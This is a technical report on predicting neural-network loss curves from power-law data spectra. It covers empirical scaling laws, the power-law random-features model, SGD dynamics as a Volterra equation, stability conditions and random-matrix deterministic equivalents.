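# Predicting neural-network loss curves from power-law spectra with deterministic equivalents from random matrix theory

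## What is being predicted, and from what information?

A loss curve shows a machine-learning model's error at each step of its training. For a family of simplified neural networks, theorists can calculate the whole curve before training from a few numbers that describe the data, the quantity to be learned, the size of the model and the training settings. The calculation uses random matrix theory, the branch of probability that studies large matrices with random entries. Its main tool is the deterministic equivalent, a non-random formula that approximates some function of a random matrix and becomes more accurate as the matrix grows.

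### Losses, training steps and spectra

The loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. Most of the theory below uses the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between prediction and truth. If a model predicts 3 and 5 when the correct answers are 2 and 7, its errors are 1 and −2 and its mean squared error is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The training loss is this average over the examples used to train the model. The test loss, or population loss, is the average over new examples from the same source. The two losses can differ greatly. For example, a polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through ten noisy measurements, giving a training loss of zero, and miss the eleventh by a wide margin.

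Nearly all neural networks learn by some variant of gradient descent. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each adjustable number, or weight, in the model. Each step subtracts the slope times a constant, the learning rate, from the weights. For a model with a single weight θ and the loss (θ − 2)², the slope is 2(θ − 2). Starting from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.25, the weight moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and the loss curve falls from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0.0625.

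The exact slope requires an average over all possible data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small batch of examples, which takes less compute but makes each step noisy. Suppose the loss above comes from predicting 2x with θx, where x is random with an average square of 1. At θ = 0 the true slope is −4, but a single example with x = 0.5 gives −1 and one with x = 2 gives −16. One-pass SGD uses each example only once, so the loss on each new batch, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of the test loss. The training and test curves therefore coincide apart from noise.

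How fast the loss falls depends heavily on how the inputs vary, which is summarized by the data covariance, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of features i and j. Suppose a data set holds the height and arm span of many people, with each measurement shifted and rescaled to have average 0 and average square 1, and suppose their average product is 0.9. The covariance matrix then has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are the uncorrelated directions of the data, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. The variance is 1.9 along the direction in which both measurements rise together and 0.1 along the direction in which one rises while the other falls. Gradient descent fits the part of the target along the first direction much sooner than the part along the second, so knowing the eigenvalues helps a lot in predicting the loss curve.

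Images and text have far more than two features. For such data, theorists commonly assume that the ordered list of eigenvalues, the spectrum, falls as a power law, with the j-th largest eigenvalue proportional to j^(-2α) for some exponent α. With α = 1 the list begins 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and the hundredth eigenvalue is one ten-thousandth of the first. An exponential decay such as 2^(-j) would have dropped below 10^(-30) by that point. A power-law spectrum therefore has a long tail of weak directions, which training keeps reaching one after another for as long as it runs. Measurements are needed to check whether real spectra have this form.

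### From fitted curves to derived ones

Interest in predicting loss curves grew out of experiments. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) traces the study of power-law loss curves back to work by Cortes and colleagues in 1993 and Hestness and colleagues in 2017. The best-known measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). They trained many transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word). The loss was the cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to the actual next token. It fell as N^(-0.076) in the number of parameters N, as D^(-0.095) in the number of training tokens D and as C^(-0.050) in the compute C, the count of arithmetic operations, as long as the other resources were not the limit.

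These exponents are small. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent, and halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take about nine thousand times as many. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, the laws became influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, so cheap runs of small models can be used to forecast expensive runs of large ones. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted the loss as a function of training step. After an initial transient, the loss at step S was close to the sum of a term that depends only on model size and a term that falls as S^(-0.76). Here S is the number of steps that training would need with very large batches.

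Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did the exercise again with over 400 models and came to different advice. For ten times the compute, the earlier fit recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data; the new one recommended that model and data grow in equal proportion. The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used the same compute budget. Their fitted law reads

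L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where 1.69 estimates the loss that remains for any model because text is partly unpredictable. They fitted the training loss and treated it as an estimate of the test loss, on the ground that the corpus was larger than the number of training tokens. This is the one-pass idealization, and it held only roughly: over 1.4 trillion tokens, training went through the main web corpus 1.24 times and through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

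The fitted parameters of this law turned out to be sensitive to how the fit was done. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the same formula. The exponent on D moved from 0.285 to 0.366 and its coefficient from 411 to about 2,085, partly because the original optimizer had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The original fit implies an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per model parameter, while the new one implies about 20, the ratio that Chinchilla used.

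Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, compared the additive Chinchilla law with a version that adds an exponent coupling model size and data. Both have an average error below 1 percent inside the range of the fitted runs, but the additive law is off by several percent at the edges. When the two formulas are extrapolated to the compute of the largest current runs, their estimates of the best ratio of tokens to parameters differ by a factor of 100. A good fit to the measured runs is therefore not much help in choosing a formula to use beyond them. Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, add that changing the learning-rate or batch-size schedule can alter the curve for the same model and data, so an exponent fitted under one schedule may not hold under another.

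Deriving the loss curve would supply its functional form, separate the exponents that come from the data from those that come from the training procedure, and indicate where a power law should stop holding. Barkeshli and colleagues object that the additive formula lacks theoretical support and sometimes conflicts with the predictions of solvable models. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, compare the project to statistical mechanics, which derives the laws of thermodynamics from the behavior of particles. However, a derivation has to start from a model simple enough to solve.

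### The power-law random-features model

Maloney and colleagues solved such a model for networks trained to completion. In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) then analyzed a version of it at every step of one-pass SGD. Their version, power-law random features (PLRF), is the main example from here on.

An input x is a list of v numbers, x_j = j^(-α) z_j, where the z_j are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of the inputs is therefore diagonal, with eigenvalues j^(-2α). The target is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs, ⟨x, b⟩ = Σ_j x_j b_j, with coefficients b_j = j^(-β). The data exponent α and the target exponent β set how quickly the input variances and the coefficients, respectively, decrease with j.

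The model has no direct access to x. A matrix W with v rows and d columns, whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/d, compresses x into the d numbers Wᵀx. W is random but stays fixed throughout training. The only trained quantities are d weights θ, which combine those numbers into the prediction ⟨Wᵀx, θ⟩. The loss is the expected squared error,

P(θ) = E[(⟨Wᵀx, θ⟩ − ⟨x, b⟩)²] = Σ_j j^(-2α) ((Wθ)_j − b_j)²

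and the second form follows because the coordinates of x are independent with mean 0, so all cross terms average to zero. Training starts at θ = 0. At step r it draws B new inputs x_1, …, x_B and updates

θ_(r+1) = θ_r − γ Σ_i Wᵀx_i (⟨Wᵀx_i, θ_r⟩ − ⟨x_i, b⟩)

with a constant learning rate γ.

At θ = 0 the loss is Σ_j j^(-2α-2β), where the j-th term is the target's energy in direction j. For α = 1 and β = 1/2 the terms are 1, 1/8, 1/27, ..., and they sum to about 1.20 when v is large. The first direction accounts for 83 percent of the initial loss and the first ten for 99.6 percent. The late part of the loss curve tracks the loss in the remaining directions, which account for only 0.4 percent of the initial loss.

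The compression also makes the loss level off at a positive floor, which falls as d grows. When d is smaller than v, Wθ can reach only a d-dimensional subspace of a v-dimensional space, and b almost surely lies outside it. Without W, there would be no floor, and we could not vary the model's size separately from the dimension of the data.

The initial loss stays finite for large v only if 2α + 2β > 1, and Paquette and colleagues find no power-law decay when 2α + 2β < 1. They always take v larger than d by some constant factor. If 2α > 1, the total variance of the inputs stays finite as v grows, and v may be infinite. If 2α < 1, they let v grow in proportion to d.

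### Notation

Papers use several conventions for the same two exponents. The main alternative is in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024), where the exponent a describes the target's energy in each direction and so already includes the eigenvalue.

| Quantity | Paquette and colleagues (used here) | Bordelon and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
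| j-th eigenvalue of the data covariance | j^(-2α) | j^(-b), with b = 2α | j^(-2α) |
| Target energy in direction j | j^(-2α-2β) | j^(-a), with a = 2α + 2β | j^(-2α-2β) |
| Number of trained weights | d | N | m |
| Dimension of the data | v | M | d |
| Capacity exponent | 2α | b | 2α |
| Source exponent | (2α + 2β − 1)/(4α) | (a − 1)/(2b) | (2α + 2β − 1)/(4α) |

The last two rows can be restated as the "source and capacity conditions" that the kernel regression literature assumed before work on neural scaling laws began. The capacity condition specifies how fast the eigenvalues decay, and the source condition specifies how easy the target is relative to them. In the example above, α = 1 and β = 1/2 give b = 2, a = 3 and a source exponent of 1/2.

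Definitions vary across the original papers. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026), the eigenvalues are j^(-α), so α there is 2α here. Lin and colleagues (2024) swap the letters a and b, using a for the eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues average the gradient over the batch, whereas the update above sums it, so their learning rate η equals γB.

### What the model stands for, and what it omits

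PLRF is literally a two-layer network with no nonlinearity and an untrained first layer, but Bordelon and colleagues interpret it more generally. When a very wide network's weights stay close to their random starting values during training (the "lazy" regime), its output is almost a linear function of those weights, and training only finds the best combination of the features provided by the random start. In this interpretation, the coordinates of x stand for the features of an infinitely wide network, W for the imperfect version of them that a finite-width network contains, d for the size of the network, and θ for everything that training changes. The matrix that links finite-width to infinite-width features in a real network is generally unknown, so the random W is a convenient substitute.

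The model's largest omission is probably feature learning. In real training, the internal features change, and the spectrum changes with them. The model also uses squared error, whereas language models use cross-entropy, and it trains with plain SGD at a constant learning rate. Its target has no noise, but this matters less, since Paquette and colleagues report that label noise leaves the scaling laws intact until the noise limits the loss.

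It is also unclear whether power-law data are the right starting point. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a random graph, a task whose data contain no power law. The loss still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of about 1.03 in model size and 0.75 in the amount of data. A power-law loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the PLRF mechanism is at work. To be credible on real networks, the theory has to predict something more specific, such as the value of an exponent from a measured spectrum, or the loss curve under a schedule not used in the fit. Wang and colleagues describe their version of the model as deliberately simple, and similarly judge it by whether the quantities it identifies as important remain predictive in language models.

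The prediction uses only the exponents α and β, the sizes v and d, the learning rate γ and the batch size B. The loss at every step also depends on the particular draw of W, which the prediction does not use. The rest of this report is about which formula gives the loss at step r from these six numbers alone, and for which model sizes, data sets and kinds of network that formula is accurate enough to rely on.

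## How do the eigenvalues of a known matrix determine the loss at each step?

After the random draw, W is an ordinary matrix of known numbers. The expected loss at every step then follows from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of one matrix built from W, and the model does not have to be large for this to work. Let Λ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which is diagonal with entries j^(-2α), and define

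e_t = Λ^(1/2) (Wθ_t − b) and H = Λ^(1/2) W Wᵀ Λ^(1/2)

The vector e_t is the model's error after t steps, with each coordinate scaled by the standard deviation of the matching input. Its squared length is the loss. The eigenvalues of H determine how fast the model trains.

### Gradient descent without noise

Suppose first that every step uses the exact slope, averaged over all possible data. The weights then change by −η WᵀΛ(Wθ_t − b), where η is the learning rate, and multiplying this change by Λ^(1/2)W gives

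e_(t+1) = (I − ηH) e_t

H is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors u_j with eigenvalues λ_j, and the components of the error along them evolve separately. Each step multiplies the component along u_j by 1 − ηλ_j. Training starts at θ = 0, where that component has size c_j = ⟨u_j, Λ^(1/2)b⟩ up to sign, so the loss after t steps is

L(t) = Σ_j c_j² (1 − ηλ_j)^(2t)

Here c_j² is the target's energy in direction j. Each term decays exponentially at its own rate. For example, suppose η = 0.5 and the target has energy 0.9 in a direction with eigenvalue 1 and energy 0.1 in a direction with eigenvalue 0.01. After 10 steps, the first direction retains about a millionth of its energy and the second retains 90 percent, so the loss has fallen from 1 to 0.09. The loss is still 0.037 after 100 steps and takes about 1,000 steps to reach 0.000004.

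H has at most d nonzero eigenvalues because W has only d columns. The error never changes along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, so the loss can fall only as far as the target's energy in those directions.

### The moving cutoff

A sum of exponentials can look like a power law if it has enough terms and their decay rates vary widely. We can see this by ignoring the compression by W and letting the eigenvalues be exactly j^(-2α) and the energies j^(-2α-2β), for infinitely many j. When ηλ is small, (1 − ηλ)^(2t) is close to e^(-2λT), where T = ηt is the training time. This factor is nearly 0 for eigenvalues well above 1/T and nearly 1 for eigenvalues well below it, so by time T gradient descent has fitted the directions with eigenvalues above about 1/T and made little progress on the others.

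The cutoff 1/T moves down the spectrum as training continues. It reaches direction j when j^(-2α) = 1/T, that is, at the index T^(1/(2α)). The remaining loss is roughly the energy beyond that index:

L ≈ Σ_{j > T^(1/(2α))} j^(-2α-2β) ≈ T^(-(2α+2β−1)/(2α)) / (2α + 2β − 1)

With α = 1 and β = 0.25 the exponent is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A run that is a hundred times longer multiplies the cutoff index by 10 and divides the loss by 100^0.75, or about 32. The sharp cutoff is a simplification, since directions near the boundary are partly fitted. Summing the exponentials properly leaves the exponent q = (2α + 2β − 1)/(2α) alone and changes only the constant:

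L ≈ Γ(1 + q) (2T)^(-q) / (2α + 2β − 1)

where Γ is the gamma function. In the example the loss starts at 1.34 and is 0.0115 at T = 100 and 0.00036 at T = 10,000. The sharp cutoff overstates the later values by a factor of 1.8.

Velikanov and Yarotsky, in *Explicit loss asymptotics in the gradient descent training of neural networks* (2021), derived this formula for wide networks in the lazy regime and calculated the exponents for some of them. For a two-layer network with ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise) and n-dimensional data, they found that the eigenvalues fall as j^(-(1+1/n)). If the target is 1 inside some region and 0 outside, the loss falls as t^(-1/(n+1)). If the target is a random wide network of the same kind, the loss falls as t^(-3/(n+1)). Their numerical curves for n = 2 and n = 4 agreed with these exponents. They also noticed that the eigenvalues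 start following their power law at a larger index when n is larger, so a run of ordinary length on high-dimensional data may end before the loss falls at the predicted rate.

*On the Effectiveness of the z-Transform Method in Quadratic Optimization* (2025) calls the same exponent the "spectral dimension" and derives the decay of the loss under gradient descent from the generating function of the sequence of losses.

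An older textbook bound holds for any spectrum. Without compression, c_j² = λ_j b_j², and λe^(-2λT) is at most 1/(2eT), so the loss is at most |b|²/(2eT), where |b|² is the sum of the squared target coefficients. The loss in the example can decay more slowly than 1/T, as T^(-0.75), because b_j² = j^(-0.5) has an infinite sum, which makes the bound infinite.

This happens with real data too. Velikanov and Yarotsky (2022), in *Tight Convergence Rate Bounds for Optimization Under Power Law Spectral Conditions*, trained a network in the lazy regime by gradient descent on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The loss fell as t^(-0.25) until very late in the run. They found that the eigenvalues fell as j^(-1.37) and the target energy beyond index j fell as j^(-0.34). The moving cutoff predicts that the loss exponent is the ratio of these two exponents, 0.34/1.37 ≈ 0.25. In the notation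 used here, they correspond to α ≈ 0.69 and β ≈ 0. This is only one data set and one kind of network, but the spectrum and the loss curve were measured separately, so their agreement is some evidence for the prediction.

### What sampling noise adds

One-pass SGD replaces the exact slope by an average over B fresh examples. Write an input as x = Λ^(1/2)z, where the entries of z are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The prediction error on this example is ⟨z, e_t⟩. Allow the label to carry independent noise ε with variance σ² as well. If ρ is the component of the error along one eigenvector u with eigenvalue λ, one step changes it to

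ρ' = ρ − ηλg, where g is the batch average of ζ(⟨z, e_t⟩ − ε)

and ζ = ⟨z, u⟩ is again a standard Gaussian. The average of g is ρ, so on average SGD takes the same step as gradient descent. The loss, however, depends on ρ², and for that we need the average of g².

Let R_t be the squared length of e_t, which is the loss without the label noise. The error ⟨z, e_t⟩ splits into ρζ and a remainder that is independent of ζ and has variance R_t − ρ². A standard Gaussian has an average fourth power of 3, so for a single example the average of ζ²(⟨z, e_t⟩ − ε)² is 3ρ² + (R_t − ρ²) + σ², or R_t + 2ρ² + σ². Subtracting the squared mean ρ² gives the variance for one example, and averaging over the batch divides that variance by B. The average of g² is therefore ρ² + (R_t + ρ² + σ²)/B. Putting this into the square of ρ − ηλg gives

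E[ρ'²] = q(λ)ρ² + (η²λ²/B)(R_t + σ²), with q(λ) = 1 − 2ηλ + (1 + 1/B)η²λ²

The survival factor q(λ) is the fraction of the squared error in this direction that remains after one step. It equals (1 − ηλ)² + η²λ²/B, which is slightly larger than the factor for gradient descent. Sampling also creates new error, given by the last term. This term is proportional to R_t + σ², the full loss on a fresh batch, so error in any one direction produces noise in all of them.

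Applying this rule t times and adding up the directions gives the loss, now averaged over the random batches:

R_t = F(t) + Σ_{s=0}^{t−1} K(t−1−s) (R_s + σ²)

F(t) = Σ_j c_j² q(λ_j)^t

K(t) = (η²/B) Σ_j λ_j² q(λ_j)^t

This is a Volterra equation, which gives the present value of a quantity in terms of all its past values. The forcing function F is what remains of the initial error. It is essentially the gradient-descent curve from before, and the two coincide as the batch grows. The memory kernel K(t) is the loss that one unit of noise still causes t steps after the noise appears. The kernel contains no c_j, so it is the same for every target.

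*SGD in the Large* (2021) gives a continuous-time version of the equation, with an integral in place of the sum, and identifies it as the renewal equation of probability theory, which also describes population growth. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum Methods on Large-scale, Quadratic Models* (2021) uses the same structure for SGD with momentum. In continuous time, the survival factors become e^(-2ηλt), and SGD differs from gradient descent with infinitely small steps only through the kernel, as *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* (2022) states explicitly. Paquette and colleagues derived the discrete equation above for PLRF without label noise, and Wang and colleagues added σ².

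For Gaussian inputs the discrete equation is exact at any v and d, given W, though a single training run will fluctuate around it. The derivation used the Gaussian assumption for the fourth power of ζ and the independence of the remainder, and real features may violate both.

These formulas use the averaged gradient of Wang and colleagues. Substituting η = γB gives the version for the summed gradient of Paquette and colleagues. The effect of changing the batch size depends on whether η or γ is held fixed. Going from B = 1 to B = 4 at fixed η keeps the speed of learning the same and cuts the noise added at each step to a quarter, while at fixed γ it makes every step four times as large.

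### When the loss stays bounded

The loss does not diverge if two conditions hold. The first is that every survival factor is below 1, so that F cannot grow. This requires η(1 + 1/B)λ_max < 2, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue.

The second concerns the feedback from noise. Let κ be the sum of K(t) over all t. (The effective ridge, a different quantity, goes by the same letter elsewhere.) One unit of loss at some step causes, through the noise it generates, κ units of loss spread over later steps. Those cause κ² units, then κ³, and so on. If κ < 1 the series adds up to 1/(1 − κ), and the loss stays bounded. If κ > 1, each round is larger than the one before, much as an epidemic grows when each case infects more than one other person. Adding up the geometric series in each direction gives

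κ = (η/B) Σ_j λ_j / (2 − (1 + 1/B)ηλ_j)

where the sum runs over the positive eigenvalues.

Wang and colleagues show with a small example why the first condition is not enough. Take one direction with eigenvalue 1, B = 1 and η = 0.7. Exact gradient descent would multiply the loss by 0.09 at each step. The survival factor is 0.58, so the first condition holds. But each step also adds 0.49 times the current loss as noise, and since 0.58 + 0.49 = 1.07, the loss grows by 7 percent per step and doubles about every ten steps. Here κ = 7/6, which violates the second condition. For B = 1, the first condition allows η up to 1, and the second only up to 2/3.

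Additional directions with nonzero eigenvalues lower the limit on η further. With B = 1 and eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on (α = 1), κ reaches 1 at η ≈ 0.61.

When η is small, κ is close to (η/2B) times the sum of the eigenvalues. If 2α < 1, that sum grows as v^(1−2α), so Paquette and colleagues must shrink the learning rate as v^(2α−1). For α = 0.25, a hundredfold increase in the data dimension requires a tenfold smaller learning rate. They also remark that κ does not depend on the batch size. In their convention, κ is Σ_j γλ_j/(2 − γ(B + 1)λ_j), so their remark is a good approximation when γ(B + 1) is small but fails close to the stability limit.

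Noise also raises the level at which the loss ends up. When both conditions hold, F falls to the floor, and setting R_t equal to R_s in the Volterra equation gives the final loss as

(floor + σ²κ) / (1 − κ)

For α = 1, B = 1 and η = 0.5, κ is about 0.67. With clean labels, the final loss is then about three times the floor, even though the model has enough weights to reach the floor. Lowering the learning rate brings the final loss closer to the floor but slows training.

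### Which spectra give a power law in time

The moving-cutoff argument assumed exact power laws for both the eigenvalues and the target, but it depends only on how much of the target's energy lies below the cutoff. Velikanov and Yarotsky had already used this fact when they assumed a power law for the target energy beyond index j and let the individual coefficients oscillate. Their later paper also dropped the condition on the eigenvalues. If the target energy in directions with eigenvalue below x is at most a constant times x^ζ, for any positive ζ, then the loss under gradient descent is at most of order t^(-ζ). The classical source condition gives the same bound with an unnecessary logarithmic factor.

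Wang and colleagues turn this into an equivalence and extend it to the noise. Define two cumulative masses, each a sum over the positive eigenvalues no larger than x:

M_F(x) = Σ_{λ_j ≤ x} c_j² and M_K(x) = Σ_{λ_j ≤ x} λ_j²

Their theorem is that the forcing function, after subtracting the floor, falls as T^(-q) if and only if M_F(x) is proportional to x^q near zero. The memory kernel falls as T^(-q) if and only if M_K(x) is. One direction is a short calculation. For long times,

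F(t) − floor ≈ 2T ∫ e^(-2Tx) M_F(x) dx

and the exponential restricts the integral to x up to about 1/T. Inserting M_F(x) = x^q gives Γ(q + 1)(2T)^(-q). The converse needs a Tauberian theorem, which recovers the behavior of a function near zero from such integrals at large T. It works because the masses are sums of squares, so contributions from different directions cannot cancel.

For exact power-law data without compression, M_F has the exponent (2α + 2β − 1)/(2α) given earlier, and M_K has the exponent 2 − 1/(2α) if α > 1/4. When α ≤ 1/4, the sum of j^(-4α) diverges and the kernel has no power law independent of the model's size.

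The loss can end in a power law in time even when the target coefficients do not follow a power law, because the kernel does not depend on the target. When the eigenvalues are j^(-2α) but the squared target coefficients fall as e^(-j), the slow directions hold hardly any energy, and the forcing function falls like exp(−c T^(1/(2α+1))) for some constant c, faster than any power of T. Wang and colleagues simulated this case with eigenvalues j^(-0.8) and 524,288 input dimensions, averaging 20 runs of SGD. The loss first followed the forcing function and then a tail of T^(-0.75), the exponent of the kernel. The late loss comes from noise left over from early steps, when the loss was large, and not from the difficulty of the target.

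In the opposite example the eigenvalues fall exponentially, as e^(-j), and so do the target energies, as e^(-τj). Each energy is then the eigenvalue raised to the power τ, so the energy below x is of order x^τ and the loss falls roughly as T^(-τ). With τ = 0.75 the exponent matches that of the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, so an observed exponent of 0.75 could come from either spectrum. A hundredfold longer run moves the cutoff from direction 10 to direction 100 in the earlier example, but here it adds fewer than five directions, each holding a large share of the remaining energy. In principle the two loss curves differ slightly, because the widely spaced eigenvalues here make M_F rise in steps and the loss oscillate slightly around the power law in log T. This case therefore strictly fails the criterion and obeys a power law only up to a bounded factor. Eigenvalues e^(-√j) are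 spaced closely enough to remove the oscillation, and with power-law target coefficients they give a loss that falls as T^(-1) times a power of log T.

The target can also be very irregular. Keeping only the coefficients whose index is a perfect square, setting the rest to zero, and enlarging the remaining ones to preserve the average energy gives a forcing function with the same exponent and constant as for the smooth target. Multiplying each coefficient by an independent Gaussian number also leaves the leading behavior unchanged. This is encouraging for applications, since the coefficients of a real task are unlikely to lie on a smooth curve.

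The power law always ends when the number of directions is finite, because the cutoff eventually passes the smallest positive eigenvalue and the remaining error then decays exponentially toward its final level. With 64 eigenvalues spread between 1 and 0.1, the power law is barely visible. In PLRF the smallest positive eigenvalue is of order d^(-2α), so the power law can hold only for T well below d^(2α). For d = 1,000, d^(2α) is about a million if α = 1 and about 4,000 if α = 0.6.

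The equivalence theorem describes a limit in which the model's width and the training time grow together. This requires the additional assumption that the spectral mass follows its power law uniformly, with no extra mass concentrated at an eigenvalue that shifts as the width grows. Wang and colleagues construct a case in which one direction carries such extra mass. The cumulative mass still matches the power law at every fixed multiple of 1/T, but for q = 1 the extra direction triples the forcing function. They assume that this does not happen for a random W when width and time grow together. Existing random-matrix results control the spectrum at a given size, but they do not by themselves prove the assumption in the joint limit.

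## What is a deterministic equivalent, and how is one computed?

The forcing function and the memory kernel still depend on the draw of W. For a model of moderate size, we could draw a W, diagonalize H numerically and evaluate both, but the result would hold only for that draw and would not show how the loss depends on α, β and d. A deterministic equivalent is a formula that uses only the data eigenvalues and the width. For a large model, it gives nearly the same forcing function and memory kernel as almost any draw of W.

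From here on, λ_j stands for the data eigenvalue j^(-2α) and μ_i for the i-th eigenvalue of H.

### Which properties of a large random matrix are predictable

Liao and Mahoney (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, start with two random vectors, each with n independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance between the vectors is about 2n, but the average of each vector's entries is within about n^(-1/2) of zero. For n = 10,000, the vectors are about 141 apart, while their averages are only about 0.01 from zero.

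Some properties of a large random matrix change from draw to draw, while others barely change. Suppose all data eigenvalues equal 1 and v = 2d, so that H = WWᵀ. The average of H over draws is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1. In a single draw, however, half of the eigenvalues are exactly 0 and, for large d, the other half spread between about 0.17 and 5.83. The eigenvectors of two draws are unrelated, but the histogram of eigenvalues is almost the same for every draw.

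The resolvent turns this regularity into something we can calculate with. For a complex number z that is not an eigenvalue of H, it is the matrix

Q(z) = (H − z)^(-1)

where z stands for z times the identity. Q has the same eigenvectors u_i as H, with eigenvalues 1/(μ_i − z). Two kinds of number computed from Q matter for the loss. One is the normalized trace, (1/v) tr Q(z), which is the average of 1/(μ_i − z) and depends only on the eigenvalues. Mathematicians call it the Stieltjes transform. The other is the quadratic form

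aᵀQ(z)a = Σ_i ⟨a, u_i⟩² / (μ_i − z)

for a fixed vector a. With a = Λ^(1/2)b the weights ⟨a, u_i⟩² are the target's energies in the eigendirections of H, so this form holds the information that the forcing function needs. For the memory kernel the trace is enough.

A non-random matrix R(z) is a deterministic equivalent of Q(z) if numbers computed from the two matrices, such as normalized traces, agree in the limit of large size. Weak, or trace, equivalence requires only the normalized traces to agree. Strong, or matrix, equivalence also covers fixed directions. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) requires uᵀ(Q − R)w to tend to zero for every pair of fixed vectors u and w of bounded length. Paquette and colleagues use nearly the same condition, testing Q − R against fixed matrices whose singular values have a bounded sum. *Scaling and renormalization in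 high-dimensional regression* (2024) uses "strong equivalence" for a slightly different condition, that (1/v) tr(AQ) and (1/v) tr(AR) agree for every matrix A with bounded eigenvalues. Because of the factor 1/v, a single direction has almost no influence on that average, so the version with vectors is the one to use for a target that points in one fixed direction.

Marchenko and Pastur found the first result of this kind in 1967, the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices. H is such a matrix, with the d columns of W as data points. Silverstein and Bai extended the result in the 1990s to general data covariances under weak assumptions. These theorems covered only eigenvalues, which was enough for many applications. Liao and Mahoney give wireless communication as an example and contrast it with machine learning, where errors also depend on eigenvectors. Equivalents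 that hold in every fixed direction, called anisotropic laws, came later. *Prediction-Only Distillation* cites Rubio and Mestre (2011) and Knowles and Yin (2017) for these. Liao and Couillet applied random matrix theory to training itself in *The Dynamics of Learning* (2018).

### Deriving the equation by removing one column

The following derivation is essentially the one that Liao and Mahoney give. Let w_i be the i-th column of W and let y_i = Λ^(1/2)w_i. Then H is a sum of d independent terms,

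H = Σ_i y_i y_iᵀ

and since the entries of w_i have variance 1/d, each term has the average Λ/d. The definition of Q means that Q(H − z) is the identity I, so

Σ_i Q y_i y_iᵀ − zQ = I

We would like to average the sum, but Q itself depends on y_i. To separate the two, let Q_i be the resolvent of H with the i-th term removed. Q_i does not depend on y_i. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a single term y yᵀ, links the two resolvents:

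Q y_i = Q_i y_i / (1 + y_iᵀQ_i y_i)

The number y_iᵀQ_i y_i in the denominator is a sum over many independent random entries, and it lies close to its average, (1/d) tr(ΛQ_i). Removing one column out of d hardly changes that trace, so we can replace it by δ = (1/d) tr(ΛQ), which is the same for all i. With the denominator fixed at 1 + δ, Q_i and y_i are independent and we can average them separately. This gives

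E[Q] (Λ/(1 + δ) − z) ≈ I

Writing m(z) for 1/(1 + δ), we get the deterministic equivalent and an equation for m:

R(z) = diag( 1/(λ_j m(z) − z) )

m(z) = 1 / ( 1 + (1/d) Σ_j λ_j/(λ_j m(z) − z) )

The second line is a fixed-point equation, because m appears on both sides, and its only unknown is one complex number m(z) for each z. Without the compression by W, the resolvent would be diag(1/(λ_j − z)), so W's only effect is to multiply every data eigenvalue by the same factor m(z). When z is far from the eigenvalues, m(z) is close to 1 and the compression makes little difference.

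Liao and Mahoney describe this derivation as heuristic because it skips the proof that the random numbers are close to their averages. Their full theorem lets v and d grow at a fixed ratio. It requires the entries of W to be independent, with the right mean and variance and no heavy tails. The entries do not have to be Gaussian, and choosing each one to be plus or minus d^(-1/2) by coin flip leads to the same R. For power-law data, Paquette and colleagues use the same equation and support it with simulations, but they do not prove an error bound. They expect a proof to need a custom analysis, because the loss is small late in training and the errors have to be even smaller than that loss.

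### A worked case with equal eigenvalues

Take all λ_j = 1, v = 2d and z = −1. The fixed-point equation becomes

m = 1/(1 + 2/(m + 1)) = (m + 1)/(m + 3)

so m² + 2m − 1 = 0 and m = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. Each diagonal entry of R is 1/(m + 1) ≈ 0.707. Replacing H by its average, the identity, would have given 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 instead. The main reason for the gap is that half of the eigenvalues of H are 0, and each of these contributes 1 to the trace of Q(−1).

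We can also find the solution by iteration, starting from m = 1 and inserting each value into the right-hand side, which gives 0.5, 0.429, 0.417, 0.415 and 0.414. Paquette and colleagues prove that this iteration converges for every z in the upper half of the complex plane, where the equation has exactly one solution with a negative imaginary part.

The formula is quite accurate on average even for very small matrices. With d = 1 and v = 2, the average diagonal entry of Q(−1) over all draws of W, computed exactly, is 0.731. A single draw can give anything between 0.5 and 1, so at this size the formula describes only the average. The spread between draws shrinks as the matrices grow, so the formula also describes individual large matrices.

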